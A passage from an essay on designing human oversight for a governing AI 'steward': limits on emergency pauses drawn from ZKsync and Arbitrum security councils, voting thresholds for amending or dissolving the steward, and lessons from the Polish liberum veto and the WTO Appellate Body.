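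A repeat pause might also require new evidence, meaning something that investigators had not already examined. This would stop four panel members from ordering the same pause every month over the same suspicion. It would also stop them if they were right and the first inquiry had been careless, so a flaw in that inquiry should count as new evidence. Judging beforehand whether the evidence is new could take longer than the emergency allows. It seems better to let the pause begin and have an independent reviewer decide within a day or two.

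Penalties are harder to get right. In the earlier model, 54 percent of pauses with four signatures are false alarms even if every member is honest. If members lost their seats after each false alarm, more than half of these pauses would lead to dismissing people who had done their job.

Members could also put down a deposit that they lose after a false alarm. Candidates for the British Parliament put down £500 and lose it if they get less than 5 percent of the vote, which discourages some frivolous candidates. But a state that wanted to halt a steward before launching an attack could repay members for any deposit an ordinary person could afford. As with the earlier penalties, members should lose office or money only if there is proof that they acted in bad faith.

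Finally, a larger body could have the power to cancel a pause. This doesn't block a justified second pause in advance, and it weakens threats, because a pause that 301 assembly members can soon end gives less bargaining power. But an assembly tired of false alarms might cancel a pause that is needed. Requiring it to wait a day or two before voting would at least give investigators a chance to present what they have found.

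### ZKsync's limited freezes

The closest working example is ZKsync, a blockchain network. A blockchain is a record of payments and other transactions that many computers keep together. ZKsync processes transactions and settles them on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. People who hold ZKsync's voting tokens decide on ordinary changes, but a small Security Council can freeze the network when it finds a dangerous fault.

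The rule has changed several times. In the design that the security firm OpenZeppelin (2024) audited in April 2024, the council could freeze the network for 12 hours, and again after three days. It could also order a seven-day freeze and repeat it after two weeks. Repeated seven-day freezes could have stopped the network a third of the time if the two-week wait began when a freeze ended, or half the time if it began when the freeze started.

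By June 2024 the developers had removed these cooldowns. They intended the council to use its power once and then wait until the network's software was upgraded, but the code didn't enforce this. A second audit by OpenZeppelin found that a malicious or hijacked council could keep the network frozen by repeating its orders, and the developers fixed the fault before the council began work in August. The founders of a steward could make the same mistake by writing a limit into the rulebook but leaving it out of the system that carries out orders.

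In April 2026 the token holders approved a proposal from the ZKsync Security Council (2026) to cut the council from twelve members to eight and the signatures needed for a seven-day freeze from nine to six, which is still three quarters. A 12-hour freeze still needs three signatures, because the council thought a minimum number of people should take part whatever the council's size. At the error rates from the earlier model, moving from three of twelve to three of eight would cut false alarms from 2 to 0.6 percent per review but raise missed dangers from 0.02 to 1.1 percent.

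ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, part of the network's written procedures, gives these current rules:

| Decision | Signatures needed |
|---|---|
| Freeze for 12 hours | 3 of the council's 8 |
| Freeze for seven days | 6 of 8 |
| End a freeze early | 6 of 8 |
| Emergency upgrade | 6 of 8, plus 5 members of a second body (the Guardians) and 3 signers from the ZKsync Foundation |

The council can change the number of signatures needed for a 12-hour freeze to anything from one to six. ZKsync's *Schedule 2* still requires nine signatures for a seven-day freeze, which is impossible on a council of eight. The April vote and *Schedule 3* both set the requirement at six, so that is almost certainly the rule in force. But it would be bad to discover this conflict between official documents during an emergency.

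Currently, after one 12-hour freeze and one seven-day freeze, the council cannot order another until an emergency upgrade has passed, however long it waits. It can therefore stop the network for at most seven and a half days on its own authority. Once a freeze expires, anyone can unfreeze the network, so the council cannot prolong the freeze by doing nothing.

This arrangement exists because a freeze is meant to give engineers time to prepare a repair. If they repair the fault, the council gets its power back immediately and can freeze the network again if a new danger appears the next day. If they can't, the council needs outside help to freeze it again. *Schedule 2* lets the three bodies pass an upgrade solely to permit another freeze. This takes fourteen signatures, so the arrangement combines a single-use rule with a rising threshold. However, those fourteen people can keep the network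 frozen indefinitely without a vote of the token holders. A steward's designer could prevent this by giving the assembly the final say on renewals.

The ZKsync Security Council's published records show no freeze up to mid-August 2026. The council reported three emergency upgrades in its first fourteen months, one of them a planned exercise (ZKsync Security Council, 2025). In April 2025 a thief used a compromised account to create about $5 million worth of tokens, and the council recovered them by offering terms for their return. The council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five more emergency upgrades between January and August 2026, all to repair faults before anyone exploited them.

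So people have often used the stronger power, which makes lasting changes, and apparently never the weaker one. This is partly for secrecy, since an ordinary vote would have revealed each fault before its repair, and a freeze would also have told attackers that something was wrong. Emergency upgrades have become so normal that in August 2026 the token holders voted to rename them "instant upgrades". Each upgrade also renews the council's power to freeze. If the steward's founders copy this rule, they should let only a real repair renew the panel's power. Otherwise, a series of minor changes could keep renewing it and leave the limit with little effect.

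ZKsync has the right structure, but we can't tell from its record whether the limit would restrain a council determined to abuse its power to pause. The stakes are also lower than with a governing superintelligence, since losing access to a payment network for a week is costly and annoying but rarely fatal.

### Freezes that councils have used

In April 2025 the council of Scroll, a blockchain network similar to ZKsync, learned of two serious faults. It paused the affected parts and then repaired them, according to the Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-04-25* (2025). ZKsync's rule assumes the same sequence of a pause followed by a repair.

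Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, has a council of twelve elected members who need nine signatures to act. On 18 April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from a service called KelpDAO. *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026) reports that the council froze about $71 million of it two days later. On 30 October the council seized funds worth about $30 million linked to a theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (Basis Desk, 2026) explains that the council temporarily changed the network's software to move the money without the thief's key.

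Critics objected that both actions showed a few people could take anyone's money. Brooks (2026) makes this criticism of the October case in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*. The concern is reasonable, since the same method would work on an innocent user's account. But nothing in these reports suggests that the council acted in bad faith, and in both cases it was responding to a large theft.

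The two freezes were 193 days apart and concerned unrelated crimes. A nine-month cooldown would have prevented the second. Each froze particular funds while the rest of the network kept running. A steward's panel will probably need many narrow pauses like these, to hold back one payment or one drug shipment, and they should not use up its power to order a full halt. Narrow pauses would still need their own limit, because a panel that could hold back any single act as often as it liked could veto a whole policy one act at a time.

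## What majority should amend or dissolve the steward

In the earlier examples, dissolution requires 400 votes, or two thirds of the assembly. That is a conventional threshold for lasting decisions, but convention is a weak reason to use it for a steward. The thresholds supported by theories of voting range from a bare majority to near-unanimity, mostly because the theories include different harms.

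### The cost of being outvoted

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. The person weighs the harm from decisions that others impose against the effort of reaching agreement. As more people have to agree, the harm shrinks and the effort grows. Unanimity eliminates the harm because anyone can refuse, but the effort rises very fast near unanimity because each holdout can demand large concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of this harm and effort.

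Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as curves without giving exact formulas, but a simple pair of formulas shows how the reasoning works. Let x be the share of people who must agree, A the expected harm if any one person could decide for everybody, and c the cost of getting half the group to agree:

- harm from being outvoted = A × (1 − x)
- cost of reaching agreement = c × x / (1 − x)

The total is lowest at x = 1 − √(c/A), so the best threshold is a simple majority if A is four times c, two thirds if A is nine times c, and three quarters if A is sixteen times c. Other curves would give different figures, but higher stakes generally justify a higher threshold.

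This theory gives no special reason for setting the threshold at one half. Buchanan and Tullock doubt that 51 percent is much better than 49. They expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could take away their rights or property. In their zoning example, changing the permitted use of a plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. Dissolving a steward that runs the hospitals, or giving it new powers, seems to be this kind of decision.

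Buchanan and Tullock's theory assumes that people can't predict which side they will be on. They accept that the theory has little relevance to a society split into permanent blocs, one of which already dominates. If a steward's water plan has favoured one region for twenty years, the people there already know how they will vote. The founders can come closer to meeting the assumption by fixing the threshold before the steward takes office, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

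More seriously, the calculation leaves out the harm done when a motion fails. People who want to be rid of a steward suffer then, just as people who rely on it suffer when a motion passes.

### When a simple majority is best

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule gives a person the best chance of getting the outcome they vote for, whether that is change or no change. Michael Taylor proved the same year that the answer is a simple majority, if each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal and decides independently.

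*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) gives a short proof of a more general version, in which some people favour change more often than others. Whatever the vote, siding with the larger group satisfies the most people, so no other rule can satisfy more people on average. The proof assumes that everyone cares equally about winning.

That assumption is doubtful for a steward, but it is easy to relax. Suppose y members of the assembly want to dissolve the steward, and each of them loses g if it stays. The other 600 − y want to keep it, and each of them loses l if it goes. Dissolution causes the smaller total loss if

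y × g > (600 − y) × l, or y / 600 > l / (g + l)

The right threshold is one half if losing the steward against one's will is as bad as keeping it against one's will. It rises to 60 percent if losing it is one and a half times as bad, to two thirds if it is twice as bad, and to three quarters if it is three times as bad. So a designer who chooses two thirds is in effect judging that losing the steward against one's will is twice as bad as keeping it against one's will.

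That judgment seems plausible for a single vote, because dissolution may be permanent, whereas a failed motion can be voted on again the next year. But if the motion gets 60 percent and fails every year for thirty years, its supporters spend much of their lives under a government they reject, and the ratio no longer seems to be two to one. The calculation also assumes that members disagree only about what they want. If the steward is secretly dangerous, keeping it harms everyone, including the members who voted to keep it.

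### Going round in circles

A vote on dissolution has two options, but an amendment may have many. Suppose the assembly can tell the steward to give priority in a drought to farms, cities or rivers, and its members rank these as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Farms | Cities | Rivers |
| 200 | Cities | Rivers | Farms |
| 200 | Rivers | Farms | Cities |

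Farms beat cities by 400 votes to 200, cities beat rivers by 400 to 200, and rivers beat farms by 400 to 200. This is a *voting cycle*, so the assembly could keep amending the rule forever, or whoever decides the order of the votes could choose the result.

A two-thirds threshold doesn't prevent this cycle, because every change gets exactly 400 votes, but a threshold of 401 would. For all three changes to pass, at most 199 members could oppose each one, or 597 in all, so at least three of the 600 members would have to support every change. Those members would have to prefer farms to cities, cities to rivers and rivers to farms, which is inconsistent. By the same reasoning, a threshold has to be above three quarters to rule out every cycle among four options, and above 90 percent for ten.

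Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found in 1988 that a much lower threshold is enough if people's views follow a certain pattern. In their model, each person has an ideal policy and prefers whatever is closest to it. The ideals must also be most common around the middle and thin out steadily towards the edges, without separate camps. If people disagree about w separate issues, some policy is then unbeatable at a threshold of

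1 − (w / (w + 1))ʷ

The required majority is 50 percent for one issue, 56 percent for two and 58 percent for three, and it never exceeds 63.3 percent however many issues there are. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) extended the result in *Aggregation and Social Choice* and showed that the average voter's favourite policy is unbeatable under a 64 percent rule when certain conditions hold.

Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, point out that by 1268 the Venetians had chosen a threshold that fits the formula. The final group of 41 electors needed 25 votes, or 61 percent, to choose a doge, the city's head of state. Venice kept this procedure until the republic fell in 1797, but the threshold was only one part of a complex system, so the procedure's survival is weak evidence about the threshold itself.

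The pattern may not hold for a steward. After a scandal, half the population might trust it completely while the other half wants it gone, and the model excludes that kind of division. If people disagree only about how much power the steward should have, and each prefers options closer to their own ideal, a simple majority already avoids cycles. The 64 percent result therefore supports a supermajority for amendments that involve several issues at once, but not for a plain choice between keeping the steward and dissolving it.

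### Thresholds that survive a vote on themselves

A high threshold offers little protection if people can lower it with fewer votes. Until 2000, some school bonds and taxes in California needed the approval of two thirds of voters. But a simple majority could change that requirement by ballot proposition, and in 2000 a proposition lowering it to 55 percent passed with 53.4 percent of the vote. If 301 members of the assembly could change the rule for dissolution, the same 301 could lower the threshold in one vote and dissolve the steward in the next.

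Barberà and Jackson use the California case to introduce a general test. A threshold of s votes is *self-stable* if there is no other threshold that s or more people would prefer. In their model, people vote on the threshold before they know what the next proposal will be. Each person has some probability of favouring change, and wants the threshold that will most often produce the outcome they favour.

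If all members have the same probability of supporting a change, they all want a simple majority, because each member is more likely to be on the larger side of a given vote than on the smaller side. This is true even if each member opposes 99 percent of changes.

A self-stable threshold is harder to find when people differ in how often they favour change. Suppose that in a group of ten, four people almost never favour change and six almost always do. The four would like a threshold of eight votes, and the six would like four votes. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. At five or six, the six have enough votes to lower the threshold to four, but the other four then have enough votes to raise it again. Barberà and Jackson also construct a group of five for which no threshold is self-stable.

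Many constitutions avoid this problem by setting a higher threshold for changing the rules than for ordinary decisions. A simple majority for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. If changing it requires two thirds, it is stable unless at least two thirds of the people want to raise the threshold or at least two thirds want to lower it. In one of the examples, 11 of 16 people want to lower it, which is just enough.

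In the model, people make up their minds independently, but a disaster blamed on the steward would move many of them at once. People might also already know how they would vote on dissolution when they vote on the threshold. Barberà and Jackson show that a single threshold is safer in this second case. If dissolving the steward and lowering the threshold both need 400 votes, the members who want a lower threshold are the ones who want dissolution but lack the votes for it, so they can't lower the threshold either.

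If 400 members support the steward, they could also raise the threshold for dissolution to 550, leaving the next generation almost no way to dissolve it. A sensible protection is to require at least as many votes to set a threshold as the threshold itself requires, so that raising it to 550 takes 550 votes. Lowering it should take the number of votes the current threshold requires. Similarly, the EU's draft constitution of 2003 let governments replace unanimity with a qualified majority in some policy areas, but only by a unanimous decision.

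### A steward that most people oppose

If dissolution needs 400 votes, a steward that 360 members want to dissolve stays in office. Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, objects to supermajorities in general for this reason. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7 percent of voters supported a new electoral system designed by a citizens' assembly. It won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but failed because the government had required 60 percent. The Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, which would have banned sex discrimination, fell three states short of the 38 it needed, and seven more votes in three state senates would have been enough.

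Schwartzberg's deeper objection is that democracies should presume that every citizen's judgment has equal merit, and that a supermajority rule gives more weight to the judgment of people who prefer the status quo. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* weakens this objection by distinguishing between voters and outcomes. A supermajority rule treats all voters alike, since anyone who changes sides changes the count by one, but it treats the two outcomes unequally. That distinction is little comfort to people who have opposed the steward all their lives and know that the rule favours keeping it.

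Supporters of supermajorities usually say that they provide stability, encourage broad agreement and protect minorities. For a steward, the argument about minorities is the weakest. A threshold of 400 protects a large minority that likes the steward. But if the steward neglects a poor region with 50 members, those members need 350 allies to dissolve it, compared with 251 under a simple majority. A small group that is doing badly has more bargaining power when it needs fewer allies. Schwartzberg likewise notes that American senators used the filibuster, which now takes 60 of 100 votes to overcome, to obstruct civil rights laws. If the founders want to protect particular minorities, it seems better to write those protections into the steward's rules.

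The argument from stability is stronger. People need to know that the payment system will still work next year, and they can't plan if every change of mood puts the steward's existence in doubt. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that Schwartzberg accepts the need for some bias towards existing arrangements. For constitutional amendments, Schwartzberg would have legislators vote by simple majority on separate occasions and then require ratification, which also favours the status quo. So they disagree mainly about whether to slow lasting changes with extra votes or extra time.

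A supermajority rule preserves the steward's legal authority but not the whole status quo, because the effects of that authority may change a great deal. A steward that people allowed to "manage traffic" might start by timing traffic lights and, forty years later, decide who may travel. The text of the rule would be the same, and the people who objected would still need 400 votes. The problem would be worse if the steward interpreted its own rules, because a simple majority could not correct an interpretation it disliked.

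### Protection against a passing mood

The protection a supermajority gives depends on how much opinion swings. Suppose the assembly votes on dissolution every ten years, each vote is independent of the last, and support for dissolution varies around its usual level in a bell curve. The table compares a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (small swings) with one of 10 (large swings).

| Needed to dissolve | Chance of ending, within ten votes, a steward that 60% usually support | Chance of ending, at the first vote, a steward that 60% usually oppose |
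|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 21% with small swings, 82% with large | 98% with small swings, 84% with large |
| 60% | 0.03% with small swings, 21% with large | 50% with either |
| Two thirds | almost none with small swings, 4% with large | 9% with small swings, 25% with large |

A simple majority is a poor rule for a decision that people can't easily reverse, because opinion could swing against even a popular steward in one of many votes. If the swings are small, a threshold of 60 percent removes almost all of this risk, and raising it to two thirds mainly protects unpopular stewards. If they are large, two thirds provides useful extra protection. Nobody knows how much opinion would swing, but the founders could start with two thirds and require the assembly to reconsider the threshold after a few votes.

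### Votes to renew

The founders could make the steward's authority expire after a fixed term unless the assembly votes to renew it, rather than letting it last until enough people demand dissolution. As with a vote to restart the steward after a pause, this default favours the people who want it off.

Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. James Madison replied that regular expiry would weaken the government and might leave a gap with no government at all. Both arguments are stronger for a steward. It could stay in office for centuries, long after everyone who agreed to it had died. But a gap would be more dangerous if people had forgotten how to run the systems the steward managed.

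The first Bank of the United States shows how a renewal vote can go wrong. Congress gave it a twenty-year charter in 1791. In 1811 a renewal bill failed by one vote in the House, and in the Senate the vice president broke a 17 to 17 tie by voting against renewal. The bank closed, and Congress had to pay for the War of 1812 without it before chartering a second bank in 1816. Other banks could take over much of the first bank's business in the meantime, but a steward might have no competitors to take over its work.

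A renewal vote also removes the protection against brief shifts in opinion. If support swings only slightly, a steward that 60 percent usually support has a 21 percent chance of losing at least one of ten renewal votes by simple majority, the same as if a simple majority could dissolve it. But its opponents don't have to organize a campaign, and its supporters have to explain regularly why it should continue.

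Renewal votes seem most useful early on. Five years after the steward takes office, many doctors and engineers will still remember how to work without it, and people will have learned things about it that the founders couldn't know. For the first one or two terms, the steward could lose office unless a simple majority renews it. After that, the founders could schedule a vote every ten years in which the steward continues unless 60 percent or two thirds vote to dissolve it. This guarantees people a regular vote without letting a tie dissolve the steward and close the hospitals.

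### Amendment, dissolution and wider powers

*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis, 2025) describes three levels of political change: a new policy, a constitutional amendment, and a new constitution. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and people attempt it only when the easier change isn't enough.

It also makes sense for amending a steward's rules to take fewer votes than dissolving it. If amending took 400 votes and dissolving took 360, 360 members who only wanted a fairer water policy would have a reason to dissolve the steward. If the numbers were reversed, they could change the policy instead. But 360 members could then also remove the steward's powers one at a time until none were left. The founders could prevent this by listing a few core functions and treating any amendment that removes most of them as a dissolution.

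There are good reasons to make it harder to widen the steward's powers than to narrow them. A mistake does more damage when the steward has more authority, and people lose the skills to do a job once the steward has taken it over. Buchanan and Tullock's case for strict rules also applies to widening, which takes decisions away from people who used to make them.

But narrowing the steward's powers can also be risky. In an assembly of 600, 301 members might respond to a privacy scandal by stopping the steward from monitoring for new diseases. If restoring that power took 400 votes, 201 members could keep people exposed to an epidemic that most of the assembly wanted to prevent. The rules could instead let a simple majority remove a power for two years, after which it returns unless a larger majority confirms the removal. The table shows one possible set of thresholds for an assembly of this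 size.

| Decision | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a power for two years | 301 | 300 |
| Remove a power permanently | 360 | 241 |
| Add a power or change the steward's goals | 400 | 201 |
| Dissolve the steward | 400 | 201 |
| Change one of these thresholds | The old or the new threshold, whichever is higher | Depends on the threshold |

The threshold for changing the steward's goals is the most doubtful of these. It stops a narrow majority from turning the steward against everyone else, but it also creates the inertia that worried Yudkowsky. Some amendments will be hard to classify. For example, an order to protect privacy by inspecting every company's computers would both limit the steward's conduct and give it a new power. When the classification is unclear, the stricter threshold seems safer, because it is easier to give the steward a power later than to take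 one back.

### Two thirds of what?

A threshold also needs a denominator, such as the votes cast or the whole membership. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule (2005) gives the example of a 100-member body in which 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 stay away or abstain. The proposal has two thirds of the votes cast but not a majority of all the members. He shows that the choice of denominator can matter more than the choice between one half and two thirds.

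If the assembly can meet with half its members present, a rule of "two thirds of those voting" would let 201 of 600 members dissolve the steward at a meeting of 301. A fixed requirement of 400 votes prevents this, but it effectively counts every absence as a vote to keep the steward. Vermeule points out that members can then help defeat a measure by staying away, without openly opposing it. That might protect a member from threats, but it would also make it harder for voters to learn who kept an unpopular steward in office.

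The problem is greater in a referendum, because many people don't vote. The table shows what different rules require at different levels of turnout.

| Turnout | Two thirds of votes cast, as a share of all eligible voters | Yes votes needed for half of all eligible voters | Yes votes needed for two thirds of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 60% | 40% | 83% of votes cast | Impossible |
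| 75% | 50% | 67% of votes cast | 89% of votes cast |
| 90% | 60% | 56% of votes cast | 74% of votes cast |

At 60 percent turnout, two thirds of the votes cast is only 40 percent of the electorate. But at that turnout, a rule that requires two thirds of all eligible voters can't be met even if every vote is for dissolution. Outdated names on the electoral roll make such a rule even stricter. If 5 percent of the names belong to people who have died or moved away, two thirds of the roll is about 70 percent of the real electorate.

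For most constitutional amendments, each house of India's parliament needs two thirds of the members who vote and also a majority of its total membership. The two requirements are equally hard to meet when three quarters of the members vote. When fewer vote, the majority of total membership is harder to reach.

For a referendum on a steward, the second requirement could be lower, such as yes votes from 40 percent of the electorate. Britain required this in the 1979 referendum on a Scottish assembly. Yes won 51.6 percent of the vote, but that was only about 33 percent of the electorate, so the proposal failed. Many Scots felt cheated, which is a risk with any rule that lets the side with fewer votes win. With a two-thirds threshold, the 40 percent requirement would less often defeat a proposal that had reached the threshold, because at 60 percent turnout or higher, two-thirds of the votes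 is already at least 40 percent of the electorate.

A minimum number of yes votes is better than a minimum turnout. Suppose a referendum counts only if half the electorate votes, and 45 percent would vote to dissolve the steward while 10 percent would vote to keep it. If the 10 percent vote, turnout is 55 percent and they lose, but by staying at home they can hold turnout to 45 percent, so the referendum doesn't count and the steward stays. If the rule were a minimum number of yes votes, staying at home would not help them.

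The right majority also depends on the number of voters. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the US amendment rule has become stricter in practice because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown. For example, if each member independently has a 60 percent chance of supporting a proposal, a two-thirds majority occurs 48 percent of the time in a committee of nine, 29 percent of the time in a council of 30, and about once in 2,000 votes in an assembly of 600. Real members influence each other and vote in parties, so the actual effect is smaller. Still, a threshold that works in a committee may be too high for a large assembly or a whole electorate.

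### Whether strict rules prevent change

Researchers disagree about how much amendment rules affect the number of amendments. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton analysed 790 past and present constitutions in 2015 and found no statistically significant effect. They thought a country's "amendment culture", meaning how willing its people are to change the constitution, mattered more.

Tsebelis reaches a different conclusion in another chapter of the same book, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*. He argues that strict rules prevent amendments, but lenient rules only make them possible. Some countries with lenient rules should therefore amend often and others hardly ever, a pattern that a method looking only at averages can miss. He compared 103 democracies, scored how strict their rules were, and asked experts on each country to judge how important its amendments had been. Where experts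 didn't respond, his team judged the amendments.

On average, these countries amended their constitutions in about one year in four. They made at least one significant change in 12 percent of years and a fundamental one in 4 percent. Countries with stricter rules made fewer amendments of every kind. He estimates that moving from 0.5, near the lenient end of his scale, to 1.25 would reduce the share of years with an amendment from about 37 to 15 percent. As he expected, countries with lenient rules also differed more from one another, especially in how often they made important changes.

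This is better evidence than a few striking cases, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused the difference. Countries that value stability may choose strict rules and also amend less for other reasons. Researchers also measure strictness in very different ways. Tsebelis's scores correlate at 0.78 with one earlier index but at only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's.

The threshold is only part of what makes a constitution hard to amend. Of the countries where a single body can approve an amendment, 89 percent require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52 percent of those where three bodies must agree. Denmark, for example, requires simple majorities in several stages. A two-thirds majority would therefore be an ordinary choice if one assembly decides the steward's future, but a designer who adds a referendum or a second chamber should consider a lower threshold.

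The comparison with constitutions applies better to amending the steward than to dissolving it, since amending a constitution rarely leaves a country without a government. It suggests that a 60 percent threshold for amendments would not necessarily lead to constant tinkering, and that a very high one would probably prevent important repairs. Such repairs matter more for a steward than for most constitutions, because its founders will have had no earlier steward to learn from.

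## The liberum veto and other unanimity rules

Unanimity is the strictest threshold a designer can choose. Its best-known failure is the *liberum veto* ("free veto") of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state in eastern Europe that its neighbours divided up in the late eighteenth century. Any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by calling out "I do not allow it", which also voided everything the session had passed. Most unanimity rules don't give anyone that much power, so the liberum veto is a strong argument against letting one person do lasting damage but only a weak one against unanimity in general.

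### How one objection came to void everything

The Sejm had three parts: the king, a Senate of bishops and high officials, and a lower chamber of about 170 deputies. Local assemblies of nobles elected the deputies and gave them instructions. The Sejm typically met every two years for six weeks. The king approved all of a session's laws together at the end, and by custom they formed a single whole, so an objection to one could defeat them all.

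For a long time the Sejm did not apply these customs strictly. *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research* (Czapliński, 1970) cites evidence that votes by simple majority were increasingly common in the sixteenth century. Nobles preferred unanimity but often achieved it by persuading opponents to keep quiet. If an opponent refused, the chamber could drop the disputed bill and continue with the others. A diarist at the Sejm of 1611 wrote that the bills someone had opposed "were crossed out and torn", while 140 others survived. In 1638 two deputies blocked some bills that another diarist thought very necessary, without affecting the rest.

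The first liberum veto is usually dated to 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session of the Sejm run past its time limit and it broke up without passing laws. Dąbrowski (2003), in *Zasada jednomyślności w rozwoju polskiego parlamentaryzmu do roku 1652*, points out that Siciński objected only to the extension, and that such an ending was not unusual. But it set a precedent. In 1669 another deputy broke up a Sejm before it had finished its debates, and laws of 1669 and 1673 recognised the right to do so. In 1688 a Sejm collapsed before it had elected a speaker.

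Part of the reason was a quarrel over the throne. The king's party wanted nobles to elect the next king before the old one died. Its opponents feared for their free elections and insisted that one deputy could stop the change. Local assemblies also gave their deputies stricter instructions, which left less room for compromise.

| Period | Sejms | Ended without passing laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1572–1652 | 69 | 11 (16%) |
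| 1674–1696, under John III Sobieski | not given | about half |
| 1697–1733, under Augustus II | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| 1734–1763, mostly under Augustus III | not given | all but one |

The first row is Czapliński's count. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes only 32 of the 53 Sejm failures between 1573 and 1763 to the veto. Counts also vary depending on which kinds of session historians include.

A few troublemakers are enough to produce such figures. If each of 170 deputies independently had a 0.4 percent chance of trying to break up a session, and one deputy could do it alone, about half of all sessions would fail. If it took three deputies, only about 3 percent would fail.

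### Buying a veto and getting round it

Because a law needed every deputy's consent, anyone who wanted to block one had to pay only a single deputy. Magnates, the great landowners on whom many lesser nobles depended, could get one of those nobles to object for them. Foreign governments also bribed deputies. Of 28 sessions broken up between 1697 and 1763, Jędruch attributes eleven to Russia, seven to Prussia and seven to France. If no session had two sponsors, only three of the 28 had no foreign sponsor.

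Russia and Prussia also protected the rule itself. Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler's *Parliamentarism in Northern and East‑Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century* includes research by Jacek Kordel on failed attempts to introduce majority voting. Many nobles opposed these attempts because they saw the veto as a guarantee of their liberty, and the neighbours opposed them because the veto kept Poland weak. When the Czartoryski family's party tried to restrict the veto in 1764, Catherine the Great of Russia made peace with Karol Radziwiłł, a former opponent and the richest man in the country, and used his network of clients against the reformers.

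Reformers could get round the veto by having the Sejm meet as a *confederation*, a league of nobles formed for a particular purpose. A confederation decided by majority, so no single deputy could break it up. The Czartoryski party used this method in 1764, according to *Polskie priorytety sejmowe w reformie ustroju państwa w okresie Oświecenia (1764–1792)*. Over the next two years the Sejm introduced majority voting on most economic and tax questions, but in 1768 conservatives with foreign support wrote the veto into a set of fundamental laws.

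Another confederated Sejm abolished the liberum veto in the Constitution of 3 May 1791, while Russia was busy with a war against the Ottoman Empire. The reformers required three quarters of the votes, rather than a simple majority, on the most important matters. Their constitution lasted barely a year. In 1793 a third confederated Sejm, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, approved the loss of much of the country's territory, and the state ceased to exist in 1795.

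So the reformers and the invaders both used the same way around unanimity. If amending a steward required unanimity, people who urgently needed to repair it would probably also invent an exceptional procedure, and anyone with enough soldiers or money could then use it. An ordinary threshold that people can meet seems safer.

### The case for the veto

The nobles had a serious reason to want a veto. Czapliński explains that a Polish king could hand out offices, money and estates on generous terms, and could probably have bought a majority whenever he needed one. Robert Walpole kept control of the British Parliament by similar means. With 170 deputies, a king would have needed to buy 86 for a majority, but under unanimity a single honest deputy could stop him.

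Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, credits the republic's institutions with protecting nobles' freedom and property, accommodating religious differences and restraining the king. The American politician John Calhoun wanted each major interest in a country to have a veto. The blog post *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* quotes his argument that government by such vetoes is workable, since Poland had taken the principle to an extreme.

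But the Sejm worked best while it applied unanimity loosely, so its successes are weak evidence for Calhoun's view. The argument about bribery supports only the right to block a particular law, which a deputy in 1611 already had and could use without destroying 140 other laws.

### Did it destroy the state?

Historians disagree about how much of Poland's decline to blame on the veto. *Funkcjonowanie sejmu w dawnej Rzeczypospolitej*, a Polish article on how the Sejm worked, argues that Władysław Konopczyński's major study of the veto spread a negative view of the Sejm as a whole when it appeared in French. Konopczyński had described a parliament already badly weakened by unanimity. Czapliński's figures for the earlier period help correct this view.

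*Incredible commitment* (2025) puts more of the blame on a small group of powerful families, whose rise it traces through the ancestry of senators. As these families gained influence, they had less interest in keeping the state going, so their promises became less credible. The king was too weak to settle their disputes. On this account, a different voting rule might have led to different kinds of obstruction.

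Still, the veto probably did real harm of its own. Poland had few permanent taxes, so a failed Sejm could leave the government without money as well as laws. Rye prices differed less between Polish cities when the Sejm was more active, perhaps because it standardised measures, taxes and tolls. Wars may explain part of this pattern, since they disrupted trade and politics.

Abolishing the veto in 1791 did not save the state, but by then its neighbours had much stronger armies and had already taken some of its land. The veto seems to have been one of several causes of the state's collapse, and foreign powers made it more harmful by paying people to use it.

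### A quick act with a lasting effect

The liberum veto combined the low threshold of a pause with the permanence of a dissolution. One deputy could end a session of the Sejm within seconds, and no vote or deadline could revive it. The next Sejm had to start again, and any of its deputies could end it too.

The equivalent for a steward would be a rule that let one panel member halt it and, at the same time, cancel every medicine order and water agreement it had made in the past two years. Even if the steward restarted the next day, people would have to redo all those orders and agreements from scratch.

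A small change would have turned the veto into something like a pause. Siciński's objection could have suspended the session for three days, and the session would then have continued unless a third of the deputies supported him. He could still have raised an alarm, but bribing one deputy would no longer have been enough to destroy a session.

If everyone must agree before anything *changes*, one member of an assembly of 600 could stop the other 599 from correcting the steward's water policy, but couldn't stop the steward from delivering water. The danger grows slowly, as old rules fit the world less well. It grows much faster if the existing arrangement needs regular renewal, because one member can then end something already running by refusing to renew it.

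### Empty seats at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes between countries, has seven seats with fixed terms. Filling a seat requires consensus, meaning that no WTO member present formally objects. The United States has used this rule to block new appointments. Howse explains in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that this disabled the Appellate Body as its members retired. All seven seats are now empty.

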